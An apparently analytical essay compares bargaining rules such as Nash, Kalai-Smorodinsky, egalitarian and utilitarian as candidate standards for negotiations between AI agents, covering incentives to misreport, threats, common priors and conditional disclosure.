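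Stastny and colleagues call the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule monotonic without qualification, but Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, shows that it satisfies only a weak form of monotonicity. Under the weak form, new possible deals can't make a party worse off if they leave the other party's best payoff unchanged. If the regulator lifts the cap of 7, A's best payoff rises to 10, and B's payoff drops from 4.23 back to 3.49. Only the egalitarian rule ensures that new possible deals never make any party worse off.

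| Property, for two parties | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky | Egalitarian | Utilitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto optimality | Yes | Yes | With a repair | Yes |
| Symmetry | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a tie-break |
| Independence of utility scale | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| New deals hurt nobody if best payoffs stay the same | No | Yes | Yes | No |
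| New deals never hurt anybody | No | No | Yes | No |

Nash (1950) proved in *The Bargaining Problem* that his rule is the only one with the first four properties, and the project example illustrates the argument. If we measure A's payoffs in units of 5 and B's in units of 4.17, the Nash deal becomes (1, 1) and every possible deal has a total of 2 or less. A larger problem containing every deal with a total of up to 2 would be symmetric, so a symmetric and Pareto-optimal rule would have to select (1, 1). When we remove the deals that aren't in the original problem, (1, 1) is still available, so the rule must still select it by independence of irrelevant alternatives. By independence of scale, the rule must then select (5, 4.17) in the original units.

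Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced independence of irrelevant alternatives with the weaker kind of monotonicity and showed that only their rule satisfies the resulting axioms. Kalai later showed that a symmetric rule with the strong kind must be egalitarian if it never picks an outcome that every party could improve on and is unaffected by constants added to a party's payoffs. No such rule can also be independent of scale, so developers won't find a rule with all these properties by looking beyond the four considered here.

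### The case for Nash

A rule whose result doesn't depend on the units of payoff suits agents from different developers. One agent may score outcomes in dollars and another on a scale that came out of its training, and there is no way to tell from the scores how many points equal a dollar. The Nash rule avoids this problem by comparing percentage changes. At (5, 4.17), raising A's payoff by 1 per cent lowers B's by 1 per cent, and no other deal would give one party a larger percentage gain than the other's percentage loss.

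The Nash rule also matches what self-interested agents would do in some natural negotiations. In Rubinstein's alternating-offers game, the parties take turns to propose a deal, and each refusal delays agreement by a round. Suppose each round of delay shrinks every payoff in the project to 90 per cent of its value. If A moves first, it offers (5.26, 3.95). B accepts, because the best it could do by refusing is to propose (4.74, 4.39) a round later, and 90 per cent of 4.39 is 3.95. A would accept B's proposal for the same reason. If a round of delay shrinks payoffs by only 1 per cent, A's opening offer is (5.03, 4.15). Kıbrıs reports a general result by Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky that the outcome approaches the Nash deal as the parties become more patient. This assumes that they are equally patient. If one is less patient than the other, it gets less.

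Van Damme found a different kind of support for the Nash rule, in a game where each party names a bargaining rule. If the rules conflict, the game removes all deals that give a party more than it asked for, and the parties apply their rules again to the remaining deals. Suppose A names Kalai-Smorodinsky and B names Nash. The first cut limits A to 5.81 and B to 4.17. B's Nash claim stays at 4.17, but A's Kalai-Smorodinsky claim falls to 5.38, then to 5.18 and 5.09, and in the end to 5, which A would also have received by naming Nash at the start. For a large class of rules, the only equilibrium is for both parties to name Nash.

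The evolutionary argument does not require clever agents. In Young's model, members of two populations repeatedly meet in pairs and play the demand game. Most demand whatever does best against the other side's recent behaviour, and a few experiment. Suppose everyone in the project example has settled on the Kalai-Smorodinsky deal, and some B players begin to hold out for a deal that gives A 0.1 less. An A player who gives in loses 1.7 per cent of its payoff, while one who refuses loses everything whenever it meets a holdout, so A players give in once more than 1.7 per cent of B players hold out. A shift of the same size towards A would take 2.4 per cent of a B player's payoff, so B players give in only once more than 2.4 per cent of A players hold out. The convention therefore drifts towards B until it reaches the Nash deal, where both thresholds are 2 per cent. The economist Rasmusen's model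 is different but uses a similar intuition, that whoever has the bigger share loses more from a breakdown and so has less reason to be tough.

However, small changes to the model produce other rules. In a contract game, where both parties get nothing unless they name the same contract, random mistakes lead to the Kalai-Smorodinsky deal. Naidu, Hwang and Bowles (2010), in *Evolutionary bargaining with intentional idiosyncratic play*, restore the Nash result by assuming that people experiment only with contracts they would prefer. In their example, the contracts pay (5, 60), (12, 20) and (36, 1). Random mistakes lead to the second, where each side gets a third of its best payoff, while deliberate experiments lead to the first, which has the largest product of payoffs. If people are also less likely to deviate the more payoff they would lose, the model produces the egalitarian rule instead,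 according to *Conventional contracts, intentional behavior and logit choice*. Bruner (2020), in *Nash, bargaining and evolution*, still finds a strong tendency towards Nash divisions in problems where the parties' positions differ.

*Sixty-Seven Years of the Nash Program* (Serrano, 2020) surveys games that lead self-interested players to each of the main solutions, not just Nash's. One version of alternating offers yields the Nash deal when disagreement would do the players little harm and the Kalai-Smorodinsky deal when it would do them a lot. Another game yields the Nash deal if the players can't revise their claims and the Kalai-Smorodinsky deal if they can revise them all. Since developers would write the negotiation protocol as well as the rule, they could write one that leads to the outcome of whichever rule they chose. The results are therefore less useful for choosing a rule than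 for matching a protocol to it, because agents have less reason to depart from a rule that the protocol would lead them to anyway.

The failure of monotonicity is a more practical concern. In the example with the new plan, B's agent loses 0.67 under the Nash rule if anyone discovers the plan, so B has an incentive to hide it. A defender of the Nash rule can answer that B still gets more than half of its best payoff of 6, and that a rule can remove this incentive entirely only by comparing the parties' utilities. But the incentive is still a drawback, because agents that search for deals together need to share what they find.

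### The case for Kalai-Smorodinsky and the egalitarian rule

Under the egalitarian rule, a larger set of possible deals can't reduce anyone's payoff, so agents never have to hide an opportunity for fear of ending up worse off. Under Kalai-Smorodinsky, an agent that discovers an opportunity has no such reason to hide it as long as the discovery doesn't change the other side's best possible payoff.

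The Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules reflect different ideas of fairness. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, gives the rationale for Kalai-Smorodinsky that a party with better options should end up better off. The rule also guarantees each of *n* parties at least 1/*n* of its best payoff if lotteries are possible. The egalitarian rule does not guarantee this, and in the project example it gives A less than half of its best payoff of 10. It is based only on the parties' gains, not their best payoffs, so it better protects a party with modest prospects.

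Kalai-Smorodinsky protects the weaker party only in some cases, so a developer that wants such protection can't rely on this rule to provide it. In Steinerberger's most extreme case, the feasible set has corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (½, 1) and (0, 1), which puts the second party at a great advantage. Nash gives the parties ½ and 1, while Kalai-Smorodinsky gives them ⅔ each. Steinerberger mentions some experimental evidence that people prefer something closer to the Kalai-Smorodinsky division. In the project example, though, B has the poorer prospects and Kalai-Smorodinsky gives it less than Nash does.

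The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule's weakness is that it relies on best payoffs that nobody expects to receive. A's claim to 5.81 depends on Plan 3, which B would never accept as it stands. Removing Plan 3 from the contract would reduce A's share, so the agents would have a reason to fight over which unacceptable proposals count as possible. In the rule's defense, those proposals do reveal something about the parties' positions. Two owners with prospects of 10 and 6 are in a different situation from two with prospects of 7 and 6, and a rule that ignores the difference could also seem unfair.

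The egalitarian rule is difficult to apply because it needs a common unit for comparing the parties' gains. Even with such a unit, equalizing gains can require one party to give up much more than the other receives. If the frontier ran straight from (0, 1) to (10, 0), the egalitarian rule would give each party 0.91, while Nash would give A 5 and B 0.5. Choosing the egalitarian rule over Nash would therefore reduce A's gain by 4.09 to raise B's by 0.41. But if both payoffs are in dollars or computing hours, A can usually take the larger gain and transfer some of it to B. The rule is therefore least wasteful in the cases where comparing the parties' gains makes most sense.

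Another complaint about the three rules that balance the parties' gains is that they give a party worse terms for being cautious. Kıbrıs imagines the European Union and a candidate country negotiating a tariff that the candidate wants high. If both are indifferent to risk, the tariff is 50 per cent. If the candidate becomes more averse to risk, it falls to 33 per cent under Nash and 38 per cent under the other two. The agent of a cautious owner therefore has a motive to act less cautious than its owner is.

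### The case for the largest total

If the project were their only dealing, B's owner would have little reason to accept the utilitarian answer, since B gets nothing. But agents may meet thousands of times, and B's owner will sometimes be in the stronger position. If the roles reverse in half of all dealings, the utilitarian rule gives each owner 10 half of the time and 0 otherwise, an average of 5. That is more than either owner would average under the Kalai-Smorodinsky (4.65), Nash (4.58) or egalitarian (4.55) rules.

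A theoretical argument also supports the utilitarian rule. An arbitrator who doesn't yet know which problem will arise can plan an answer for each possibility. Reviewing work by Myerson and Baris, Peitler (2024) explains in *Rational Bargaining* that requiring the average of those answers to be the right answer to the average problem leads to the utilitarian rule.

However, positions may not even out. If B has the stronger role in only a fifth of dealings, it averages 2 under the utilitarian rule and 4.33 under Nash. In this example, B prefers the utilitarian rule only if it has the stronger role in at least 45 per cent of dealings. A developer with a small product and weak outside prospects has little reason to expect that. The utilitarian rule also gives everything to a party that gains slightly more than the others from each item.

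Developers could also get most of the benefit by applying a rule to a whole series of dealings at once. If the project described above is paired with one with the roles reversed, the best plan for the pair gives A 10 from the first and B 10 from the second. The combined problem is symmetric, so all four rules select this plan. Payments have a similar effect. If the payoffs are in money, the agents can choose Plan 3 and have A pay B 5. Nash noted in 1950 that his solution gives both bargainers the same money profit when they can pay each other, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules give the same split. The utilitarian rule allows this split and any other that totals 10. Much of the conflict between the rules comes from treating each deal separately and ruling out compensation.

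### Three or more parties

The Nash rule extends to any number of parties by maximizing the product of all their gains, and it keeps the same axioms. Serrano reports several negotiation games for many players whose outcomes approach a weighted version of the rule.

The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule does worse, because with three or more parties it can leave gains unused. Suppose A and B compete for one machine, which they can allot by coin toss, while C gains 1 whichever of them wins. A and B can each expect half of their best payoff. The rule gives every party the same fraction of its best payoff, so C would also get only a half, although it could have the whole 1 without making A or B worse off. *Implementing the Lexicographic Maxmin Bargaining Solution* (Goel and Krishnaswamy, 2018) describes a failure of this kind. It also notes that with three or more parties no rule can combine Pareto optimality,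 symmetry and monotonicity.

Imai (1983), in *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution*, repairs the rule by raising the smallest fraction as far as possible, then the next smallest, and so on. In the example, C gets its 1. Imai's version is still independent of scale and keeps a limited form of monotonicity. Applying the same procedure to gains instead of fractions repairs the egalitarian rule.

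With three parties, two of them can also leave and make their own deal. Suppose A, B and C can earn 9 together and divide it freely. Any rule that treats them alike gives each 3. If A and B could earn 8 without C, they would do better to leave and take 4 each. Treutlein shows that the Nash rule can be unstable in this way, and so can the others, since none depends on what smaller groups could achieve. In this case the parties can prevent this by giving C no more than 1. But if every pair could earn 8 alone, no division of 9 would be stable, because satisfying all three pairs would take at least 12.

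Samet and Kalai (1985), in *Monotonic Solutions to General Cooperative Games*, extend the egalitarian solution to problems in which any group can cooperate. Under some weak further axioms, egalitarian solutions are the only monotonic ones. If developers expect shifting coalitions and want every group to welcome new opportunities, this result is a strong argument for equal gains, provided the developers can measure gains in a common unit.

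A standard for many parties must also define a party, and it should count owners rather than agents. If A and B divide 9 equally, each gets 4.5. If A's owner could send two agents and have each count as a party, the 9 would be split three ways and that owner would get 6.

### Plans that nobody can divide

The project example allowed lotteries between plans. Without them, the agents have only three options, and the rules' choices differ less. Plan 2 has the largest product, the largest minimum fraction of a best payoff and the largest minimum payoff, so the Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules can all select it. For the Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules, this assumes that each maximizes the smallest figure, since requiring exact equality would throw away part of B's gain. Only the utilitarian rule still selects Plan 3.

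Insisting on equality can leave everyone with nothing when goods are indivisible. If two agents want one machine and cannot use a lottery, the only way to give them equal fractions of their maximum gains is to give the machine to neither. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (2020) identifies this as a general flaw in the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, under which nobody gains if one party can gain only when the others don't. A coin toss solves the problem by giving each agent an even chance of getting the machine.

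Once lotteries are available, the Nash rule no longer selects Plan 2. It selects (5, 4.17), which the agents reach by rolling a die and following Plan 3 on a six and Plan 2 otherwise. Peitler considers this irrational. A decision-maker who obeys the standard axioms of expected utility values a lottery at the average of its outcomes, so a lottery can't be better than the best of them. If Plan 2 was the right choice without dice, it should remain a right choice with dice. Peitler shows that the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule also fails this test.

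He instead derives relative utilitarianism, which divides each party's payoff by its best payoff and then maximises the sum. In the project example the scores are 1 for Plan 1, 0.4 + 0.83 = 1.23 for Plan 2 and 1 for Plan 3, so the rule selects (4, 5) with or without lotteries. Rescaling a party's payoffs does not change the choice, and the rule works for any number of parties. Unlike plain utilitarianism, it does not leave B with nothing in this example. It can still give everything to one party in other problems, and when two parties claim a single indivisible machine, giving it to either one scores the same.

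Peitler accepts coin tosses as a way to break ties, to satisfy people who care about procedure or to restrain a biased arbitrator. He sets the last reason aside because he assumes his arbitrator is unbiased. Rival developers cannot assume this about one another, so they have more reason to value a public lottery than he allows. They also need a rule that all of them will accept, even if it does not make them behave like a single rational person. A known chance of winning may be easier to accept than a certain loss.

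### One rule or a different one for each domain

Kıbrıs points out that an axiom can be desirable in one application but not another, which suggests that a standard should vary with the application. When agents trade goods for money, they can maximise the total and divide the profit equally, and the choice of rule hardly matters. When the same owners deal with each other often, applying a rule to the whole series can let them take the largest total each time and even out the shares across deals. When agents share computing hours or another resource with a natural unit, equal gains are simple to calculate and give nobody a reason to hide new capacity. The choice is hardest in single, high-stakes encounters with no common unit and no way to compensate anyone. There the egalitarian and utilitarian rules depend on an arbitrary choice of scale, which leaves Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky and relative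 utilitarianism.

Of the four rules, Nash has the strongest case for being the default. It extends to many parties without modification, doesn't depend on extreme proposals and has the most support from models of self-interested bargaining. It violates monotonicity, which is a serious drawback, but Kalai-Smorodinsky only partly fixes this for two parties and needs Imai's modification for more than two.

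If the rule varies by domain, the agents can come into conflict over which domain they are in. In the project example, B would gain by describing the project as a shared resource, which calls for equal gains, and A by describing it as one of a long series, which calls for the largest total. A standard should therefore switch rules only on facts that both agents can check, such as whether a payment channel exists or whether the owners have already signed a contract covering the series. If the agents can't establish such a fact, they should use the default.

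## The utilities, fallback payoffs and beliefs the rule depends on

Two agents can follow the same rule and still make incompatible claims. Suppose both agents in the project example apply the Nash rule, but B's agent thinks Plan 3 is worth 8 to A's owner instead of 10. The rule selects the lottery between Plans 2 and 3 on A's figures, but Plan 2 on B's. Both agents have calculated correctly, so neither has a reason to give way. Developers who agree on a formula also have to agree on how their agents will obtain its inputs: each party's utilities and fallback payoff, and the beliefs that stand in for facts only one party knows. Agents can be wrong about any of these, and they can often gain by lying about them.

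### Measuring utilities

A developer can measure an owner's utilities by asking it to choose between lotteries. A's owner values Plans 1, 2 and 3 at 0, 4 and 10, so it is indifferent between Plan 2 for certain and a lottery with a 40 per cent chance of Plan 3 and a 60 per cent chance of Plan 1. *An Ordinal Bargaining Solution with Fixed-Point Property* (2014) notes that rankings are easier to elicit than utilities, but that none of the well-known bargaining solutions can work from rankings alone. Shapley showed in 1969 that when two parties choose from a continuous range of deals, the only rules that use nothing but rankings either let one party dictate or always leave the parties at their fallbacks.

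*Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* (2025) finds a related limit for a mediator that can ask each party only which way it would like to move a proposed deal. Stretching one party's utilities unevenly can change the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky outcomes without changing any of that party's answers, so the mediator cannot find either outcome.

An agent could try to infer the other side's utilities from its past behaviour. Clifton shows in *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings* that this can fail however much behaviour the agent observes. In his example, a proposer offers a share of one unit, and both sides get nothing if the responder refuses. The responder always refuses offers below 0.2. It might dislike unfair offers, be building a reputation that will bring better offers later, or both. If dislike accounts for 0.15 of the threshold and reputation for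 0.05, a model with these two figures swapped predicts exactly the same behaviour.

The difference affects the outcome in a one-off encounter, where reputation doesn't matter. The responder will now accept anything above 0.15, but the swapped model predicts that it will accept anything above 0.05. A proposer that gives the swapped model a 90 per cent probability expects 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855 from the lower offer and 0.85 from the higher one. It makes the lower offer, the responder rejects it, and both get nothing. Clifton acknowledges that he chose a prior that would produce a bad outcome, but no amount of data from the earlier games would have corrected that prior.

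### What a false report earns

The simplest way for an agent to lie is to misreport the scale of its utility, which affects the outcome under the egalitarian and utilitarian rules. If A reports half its true utility in the project example, the egalitarian rule raises its real payoff from 4.55 to 6.25 and lowers B's to 3.13. If A reports a tenth, it gets 8.93. If both report half, each gets 4.55 again, but each then has a reason to report even less. Under the utilitarian rule, agents gain by exaggerating instead. If B multiplies its reported payoffs by five, the rule selects Plan 1, B's favourite.

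When agents divide several items, they can also misreport selectively. *Dividing goods or bads under additive utilities* (2016) shows that under the egalitarian rule, an agent gains by understating the value of the items it will receive and overstating the value of the items others will receive. Negotiators do the same when they belittle the other side's concessions and exaggerate their own.

Under the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules, a developer cannot change the outcome by lying about the scale of its utilities, but it can by lying about its attitude to risk. Suppose A claims that a 20 per cent chance of Plan 3 would be as good as Plan 2, when the true figure is 40 per cent. Plan 3 is then worth 20 on A's reported scale. Under the Nash rule, this lie raises the chance of Plan 3 from 17 to 37.5 per cent and A's true payoff from 5 to 6.25. Under Kalai-Smorodinsky, it raises A's true payoff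 from 5.81 to 6.33.

The cautious country in the tariff example could have gained in the same way. Suppose A and B split one unit of a good, with A getting *x* and B getting 1 − *x*. A's utility is √*x*, and B's is linear, at 1 − *x*. The product of their utilities, √*x* × (1 − *x*), is largest at *x* = 1/3, so A gets a third. If A claims that its utility is also linear, the product becomes *x* × (1 − *x*), and A gets half.

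Crawford and Varian (1979), in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*, analysed what happens when both sides can lie in this way. Kıbrıs (2002), in *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining*, summarises their finding that, under the Nash rule, each agent does best to claim the least risk-averse utility it can, whatever the other claims. If neither can credibly claim to enjoy risk, both claim linear utility and split the good equally. A standard for sharing computing hours could therefore stipulate linear utility, which the agents would have claimed anyway. A cautious owner would then no longer get less for being honest.

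When agents bargain over several goods, an agent can lie about which goods it prefers as well as about its attitude to risk. Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, treats the agents' reports as moves in a game. He shows that, for a class of rules that includes Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky, the game can have an equilibrium in which each agent gets what it would have bought in a market where all agents started with equal incomes.

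Suppose two agents are dividing 100 computing hours and 100 terabytes of storage. A's owner values an hour at 2 and a terabyte at 1, while B's owner values an hour at 1 and a terabyte at 2. With equal incomes, A would buy all the hours and B all the storage. In the corresponding equilibrium, both agents claim that an hour and a terabyte are worth the same to them. Given these reports, any division that gives each agent 100 units in total is equally good, and the agents use the tie-breaking procedure to give A the hours and B the storage. Each owner gets a value of 200, compared with 150 if they had split both resources in half. Honest reports would have led to the same division.

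It would hardly matter whether developers had chosen Nash or Kalai-Smorodinsky if agents always reached this equilibrium, but the reporting game can have others. Kıbrıs warns that manipulation may even lead to an outcome that is not Pareto optimal. He extends Sobel's result to many agents who each strictly prefer having some of every good. He also points out that a planner could steer agents towards the market outcome by accepting only linear utilities. A standards body could do the same by setting a report format that allows only linear utilities.

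Limiting the format still leaves some opportunities to lie. In *Random Assignment Under Bi-Valued Utilities* (2020), each item is worth either 0 or 1 to an agent, yet an agent can raise its payoff under the Nash rule from 1/2 to 11/20 by misreporting. *Lying in negotiations* concludes that there is no principled way to get rid of liars and suggests choosing the rule that gives them the smallest return while preserving the gains from trade. Developers could reasonably add this test, but the return from lying depends on what lies an agent can tell and how much it knows about the other side.

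An honest agent may also pass on its owner's lies. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (2021) studies people who give false preferences to their own learning agents. In one two-player game, a player who lied while the other was honest raised its payoff from 1/3 to 2/5. When both players chose their best lies, the payoffs returned to what honesty would have given them. The paper proves that this happens in a class of games in which the players' interests are opposed, but developers can't count on it in bargaining, where the parties' interests partly coincide.

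### Hidden and invented tasks

Agents can also lie about facts. Rosenschein and Zlotkin imagine two postal agents that can exchange letters before setting out on a circular route 8 units long. Agent 1 has letters for two addresses and agent 2 has a letter for one, and each would walk 8 units to deliver its own letters. If both are honest, they toss a coin to decide who delivers everything, so each expects to walk 4 units.

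Now suppose agent 1 hides the letter for the nearer address and claims that its own round would take only 6 units. It can't be expected to accept a round of 8 units, so agent 2 takes all the declared letters. Agent 1 then secretly delivers the hidden letter and walks only 2 units.

This lie no longer helps agent 1 if the agents may use a weighted lottery. If agent 1 delivers everything with probability *p*, it appears to save 6 − 8*p* units and agent 2 saves 8*p*. The Nash rule maximises the product of these savings, which is largest at *p* = 3/8. Agent 1 therefore walks 8 units with probability 3/8 and 2 units otherwise. On average it walks 4.25 units, slightly more than if it had been honest.

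An agent might instead invent a letter to a distant address to justify taking the more convenient part of the route, which Rosenschein and Zlotkin call a phantom task. Under a lottery, the agent may have to hand the letter over, so a severe enough penalty deters the lie. A decoy letter is harder to deal with because the agent can produce it on demand, for instance by scribbling a note to "Dear Resident".

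Whether an agent benefits from decoys depends on how the costs of tasks combine. Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1996), in *Mechanism design for automated negotiation, and its application to task oriented domains*, prove that no lie is beneficial in concave domains if one agent does everything and a lottery decides which. In a concave domain, adding a task to a long list never costs more than adding it to a shorter list that the long one contains. Sending faxes is an example if the only cost is connecting to each destination. Postal rounds are usually not concave, since a detour that costs nothing on one round may cost 2 units on a longer one. They are still subadditive, meaning that doing two lists of tasks together never costs more than doing them separately. In subadditive domains, an agent can often benefit from decoys, and can find ones that work without knowing all of the other agent's tasks.

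*Lies in Multiagent Subadditive Task Oriented Domains* extends these results to more than two agents. Developers could therefore choose a protocol that makes honesty the best strategy for some kinds of work, but they would first have to show that the work is one of those kinds.

The trade-off is less favourable when agents know each other's goals but not how much those goals are worth to them. Each driver at a crossroads, for example, can see which way the other is going but not how urgent the journey is. For such cases, Zlotkin and Rosenschein, in *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*, find that a strict mechanism is more stable but less efficient than a tolerant one.

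### How fallback payoffs reward threats

If the 100 hours in the cluster example count as 1, raising A's fallback payoff from 0 to 0.2 changes an even split to 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. A would be willing to spend up to 0.1 on an alternative it never expects to use, and B has the same incentive. If each spends 0.05 to raise its fallback payoff to 0.2, they are back to an even split and have wasted a tenth of the total.

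A could also get 0.6 by lowering B's fallback payoff to −0.2, for instance by threatening to disrupt B's other work. Or A could lie about having an alternative. A signed offer from another supplier would prove that the alternative exists, but many fallbacks leave no such evidence. If the talks succeed, nobody finds out what would have happened if they had failed.

In 1953 Nash extended his model to cover threats. Each party first commits to what it will do if there is no deal, and the parties then bargain with the resulting payoffs as their fallbacks. Suppose the parties can pay each other, the best joint plan is worth *T*, and the threats would leave A with *a* and B with *b*. A then gets (*T* + *a* − *b*)/2, and B gets the rest. Each party therefore chooses the threat that maximises its own fallback payoff minus the other's. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* describes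 the CoCo value, a solution for games with payments, as based on the same contest played between coalitions.

In the following example, only B can act, while A can pay B.

| B's action | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Joint plan | 7 | 3 |
| B's favourite | 1 | 4 |
| Sabotage | −5 | 3 |

B's best threat is sabotage, which leaves it 8 ahead of A. B therefore gets (10 + 8)/2 = 9 of the 10 that the joint plan produces, and A gets 1. B doesn't have to carry out the threat. But every extra point of damage that B could do to A would bring B another half point, so B's developer has a reason to make it more dangerous.

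### Rules that give threats less weight

One remedy is to assume that B would do what is best for itself if the talks failed. The fallback payoffs are then 1 for A and 4 for B, and an even split of the remaining 5 gives A 3.5 and B 6.5. This keeps sabotage out of the fallback only as long as sabotage isn't B's best option. If sabotage gave B a payoff of 4.01 instead of 3, it would become the fallback, and B's share would rise from 6.5 to about 9.5. B would then have a reason to arrange its affairs so that its best option also hurt A.

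A later post in the same series as *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* proposes the ROSE value, which avoids this jump. In the example, A pays B just enough to make the joint plan as good for B as its favourite action, so B gets 4 and A gets 6. If sabotage were worth 4.01 to B, B would get 4.01. The harm to A isn't part of the calculation, so B gains nothing from being able to cause more of it.

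For cases like this, in which one party acts and the other can only pay, the ROSE value is the only solution that meets five conditions:

- each party gets at least what it can secure alone;
- the outcome is Pareto optimal;
- adding a duplicate of an existing action changes nothing;
- extra options never make the acting party worse off;
- a free ability to destroy the other's payoff changes nothing.

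One objection is that the acting party gets none of the surplus. A baker whose bread is already in the shop would receive a cent for it, because the baker's only alternative is to throw it away. The baker can avoid this by agreeing on a price before buying the flour, but a standard would have to specify when negotiations begin. The argument is also weaker when both parties can act. The proof then needs conditions that are less obvious, some games have several ROSE values, and the inventor of the ROSE value found that some conditional threats might still work.

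Another approach is to treat an alternative as a minimum rather than as a starting point. Ray and Vohra's (2024) solution for coalitions still maximises the product of the parties' gains over their fallbacks, but it requires that each group get at least what it could get by leaving. In the earlier example, where A and B could earn 8 of the 9 without C, A and B get 4 each and C gets 1.

If developers treated a single party's alternative in the same way, an alternative worth 0.2 would leave an even split of one unit unchanged, while one worth 0.6 would raise that party's share to 0.6. Parties would then have no reason to build up small alternatives, but they would still need a baseline for measuring gains and could fight over that instead.

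### When agents hold different priors

Suppose A threatens to do serious damage unless B hands over some resources. B doesn't know whether A is committed to carrying out the threat. B would lose 20 units of utility by giving in and 100 from the damage, so it should give in only if it thinks the probability that A is committed is above 20 per cent.

Clifton uses a threat of this kind to illustrate what he calls the prior selection problem. Suppose A thinks B puts the probability at 30 per cent. A expects B to give in, so it commits itself and makes the threat. But B puts the probability at 10 per cent and refuses. A carries out the threat, which is the worst outcome for both. If both had known B's figure was 30 per cent, B would have given in, and if both had known it was 10 per cent, A would not have made the threat. A common prior, a shared starting probability for facts that only one party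 knows, therefore prevents the damage in this model, but it doesn't prevent extortion, since B still loses 20 if the shared figure is high enough.

To give the agents a common prior, Clifton suggests that developers agree on a way to measure how well a probability fits data that both sides can see. In a high-stakes encounter, both agents would then use the probability that fits best. If comparable agents had made 50 threats and carried out 15, for example, minimising the squared error would give 15/50, or 30 per cent. The agents wouldn't need to have the same learning algorithm. They can't get a common prior by averaging their reported beliefs, because B would understate its figure to discourage threats.

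This moves much of the disagreement to the choice of data. If a broader record showed that agents had carried out 50 of 500 threats, the figure would be 10 per cent, and A and B would prefer different records. Developers would have to define the relevant record before they knew which side their agents would be on. Clifton also leaves open how agents should decide whether to use the common method in a particular encounter.

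### Private information and missed trades

A shared estimation method could have saved the sale in Xie's pricing example, where the two agents estimated the buyer's value at 100 and 60. If the method had led both to 80, they could have split the surplus at a price of 60. But in many trades the buyer's agent knows what the goods are worth to the buyer and has a reason to understate it.

The second-price rule from the telephone example solves this problem for one side of a market. For honesty to be the best policy for both sides, neither party's price can depend on its own report. Suppose the goods cost the seller 0.5 and are worth 0.7 to the buyer. The buyer would pay 0.5, the lowest value it could have reported and still bought the goods. The seller would receive 0.7, the highest cost it could have reported and still sold them, so somebody else would have to supply the 0.2 difference.

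Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no procedure can ensure that a buyer and seller trade whenever trade would benefit both. Their proof assumes that the seller's possible costs overlap with the buyer's possible values, and that both take part voluntarily without a subsidy.

The loss can be moderate. Suppose that the cost and the value are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and that the parties trade at the midpoint of their bids if the buyer's is higher. In the best-known equilibrium, a seller with cost *c* asks for 2*c*/3 + 1/4 and a buyer with value *v* offers 2*v*/3 + 1/12. In the example above, the seller asks for 0.58 and the buyer offers 0.55, so they don't trade. Trade happens only when the value exceeds the cost by at least 0.25. The parties achieve about 84 per cent (27/32) of the possible gains, and no other procedure does better in this case. A shared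 rule for dividing the surplus would not recover the remaining 16 per cent, because the parties would still have a reason to misreport their cost and value.

### Disclosing information on conditions

Myerson and Satterthwaite's result assumes that neither party can prove what it knows. If the parties can, they may have good reason to. A seller with low costs may prefer to hide them, but a country with a strong army would want to show its strength. Its rival would then take silence as a sign of weakness, so the next strongest type of country would also want to prove its strength, and so on. Economists call this unravelling.

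*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (Di Giovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives an example in which a country has reason to hide its strength, even though doing so can lead to war. Country 1 offers to divide a territory with country 2, and they go to war if country 2 refuses. Only country 2 knows how strong its army is. Country 2 also has a weak point in one of two places. Country 1 won't attack at random because it would lose more from a wrong guess than it would gain from a right one. But inspectors sent to assess the army would also discover the weak point, and country 1 would then attack it. A strong country 2 therefore keeps the inspectors out. If country 1 thinks country 2 is unlikely to be strong, it offers too little, and a strong country 2 refuses and goes to war.

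An AI agent that shows its source code to prove one fact may also reveal everything else it knows. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) finds that when the other party would use what it learned to take all the gains, a party that can disclose evidence may end up worse off, in some equilibria, than if it had no evidence to show.

In Di Giovanni and Clifton's solution, each agent reveals its information and plays its part in an agreed outcome if the others are committed to doing the same. If one is not, the rest share information among themselves, reveal nothing to it and punish it. Country 2, for example, would admit the inspectors only if country 1 had committed to offering the agreed division and not exploiting the weak point.

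The paper proves that such agents can reach, in equilibrium, any feasible outcome that gives each of them at least what it could expect under punishment. This includes efficient outcomes that Myerson and Satterthwaite's result rules out when agents can only make unverified claims. Here, an agent can refuse to disclose information but can't disclose anything false.

If each program waits to see whether the other will disclose, neither will ever finish. Di Giovanni and Clifton avoid this by having their programs simulate each other but, with a small probability, disclose and cooperate without checking. A shared random signal makes all the programs do this at the same point, which ends the chain of simulations. A cheat can exploit the unchecked cases, but making them rarer reduces its expected gain. These programs can also cooperate with programs that are written differently, unlike a program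 that cooperates only with exact copies of itself.

Transparency allows good outcomes but doesn't rule out bad ones. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) proves that every equilibrium in which players choose fixed actions remains an equilibrium however much programs can see of each other. In the demand game, two agents that each insist on all 100 hours would still be in equilibrium, because neither could gain by switching to a program that reads the other's code. Conditional disclosure therefore needs an agreed target outcome, which a shared rule could provide.

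Di Giovanni and Clifton describe their framework as an ideal that the AI systems of 2023 could not meet. An agent would have to prove that the code it shows governs its behaviour, without revealing its private information. One option is to keep that information in a separate module. Another is to place copies of the agents in a sealed environment, where they can read each other's code but report only what each agent has agreed to disclose. If a copy tries to send out anything else, the environment deletes its contents.

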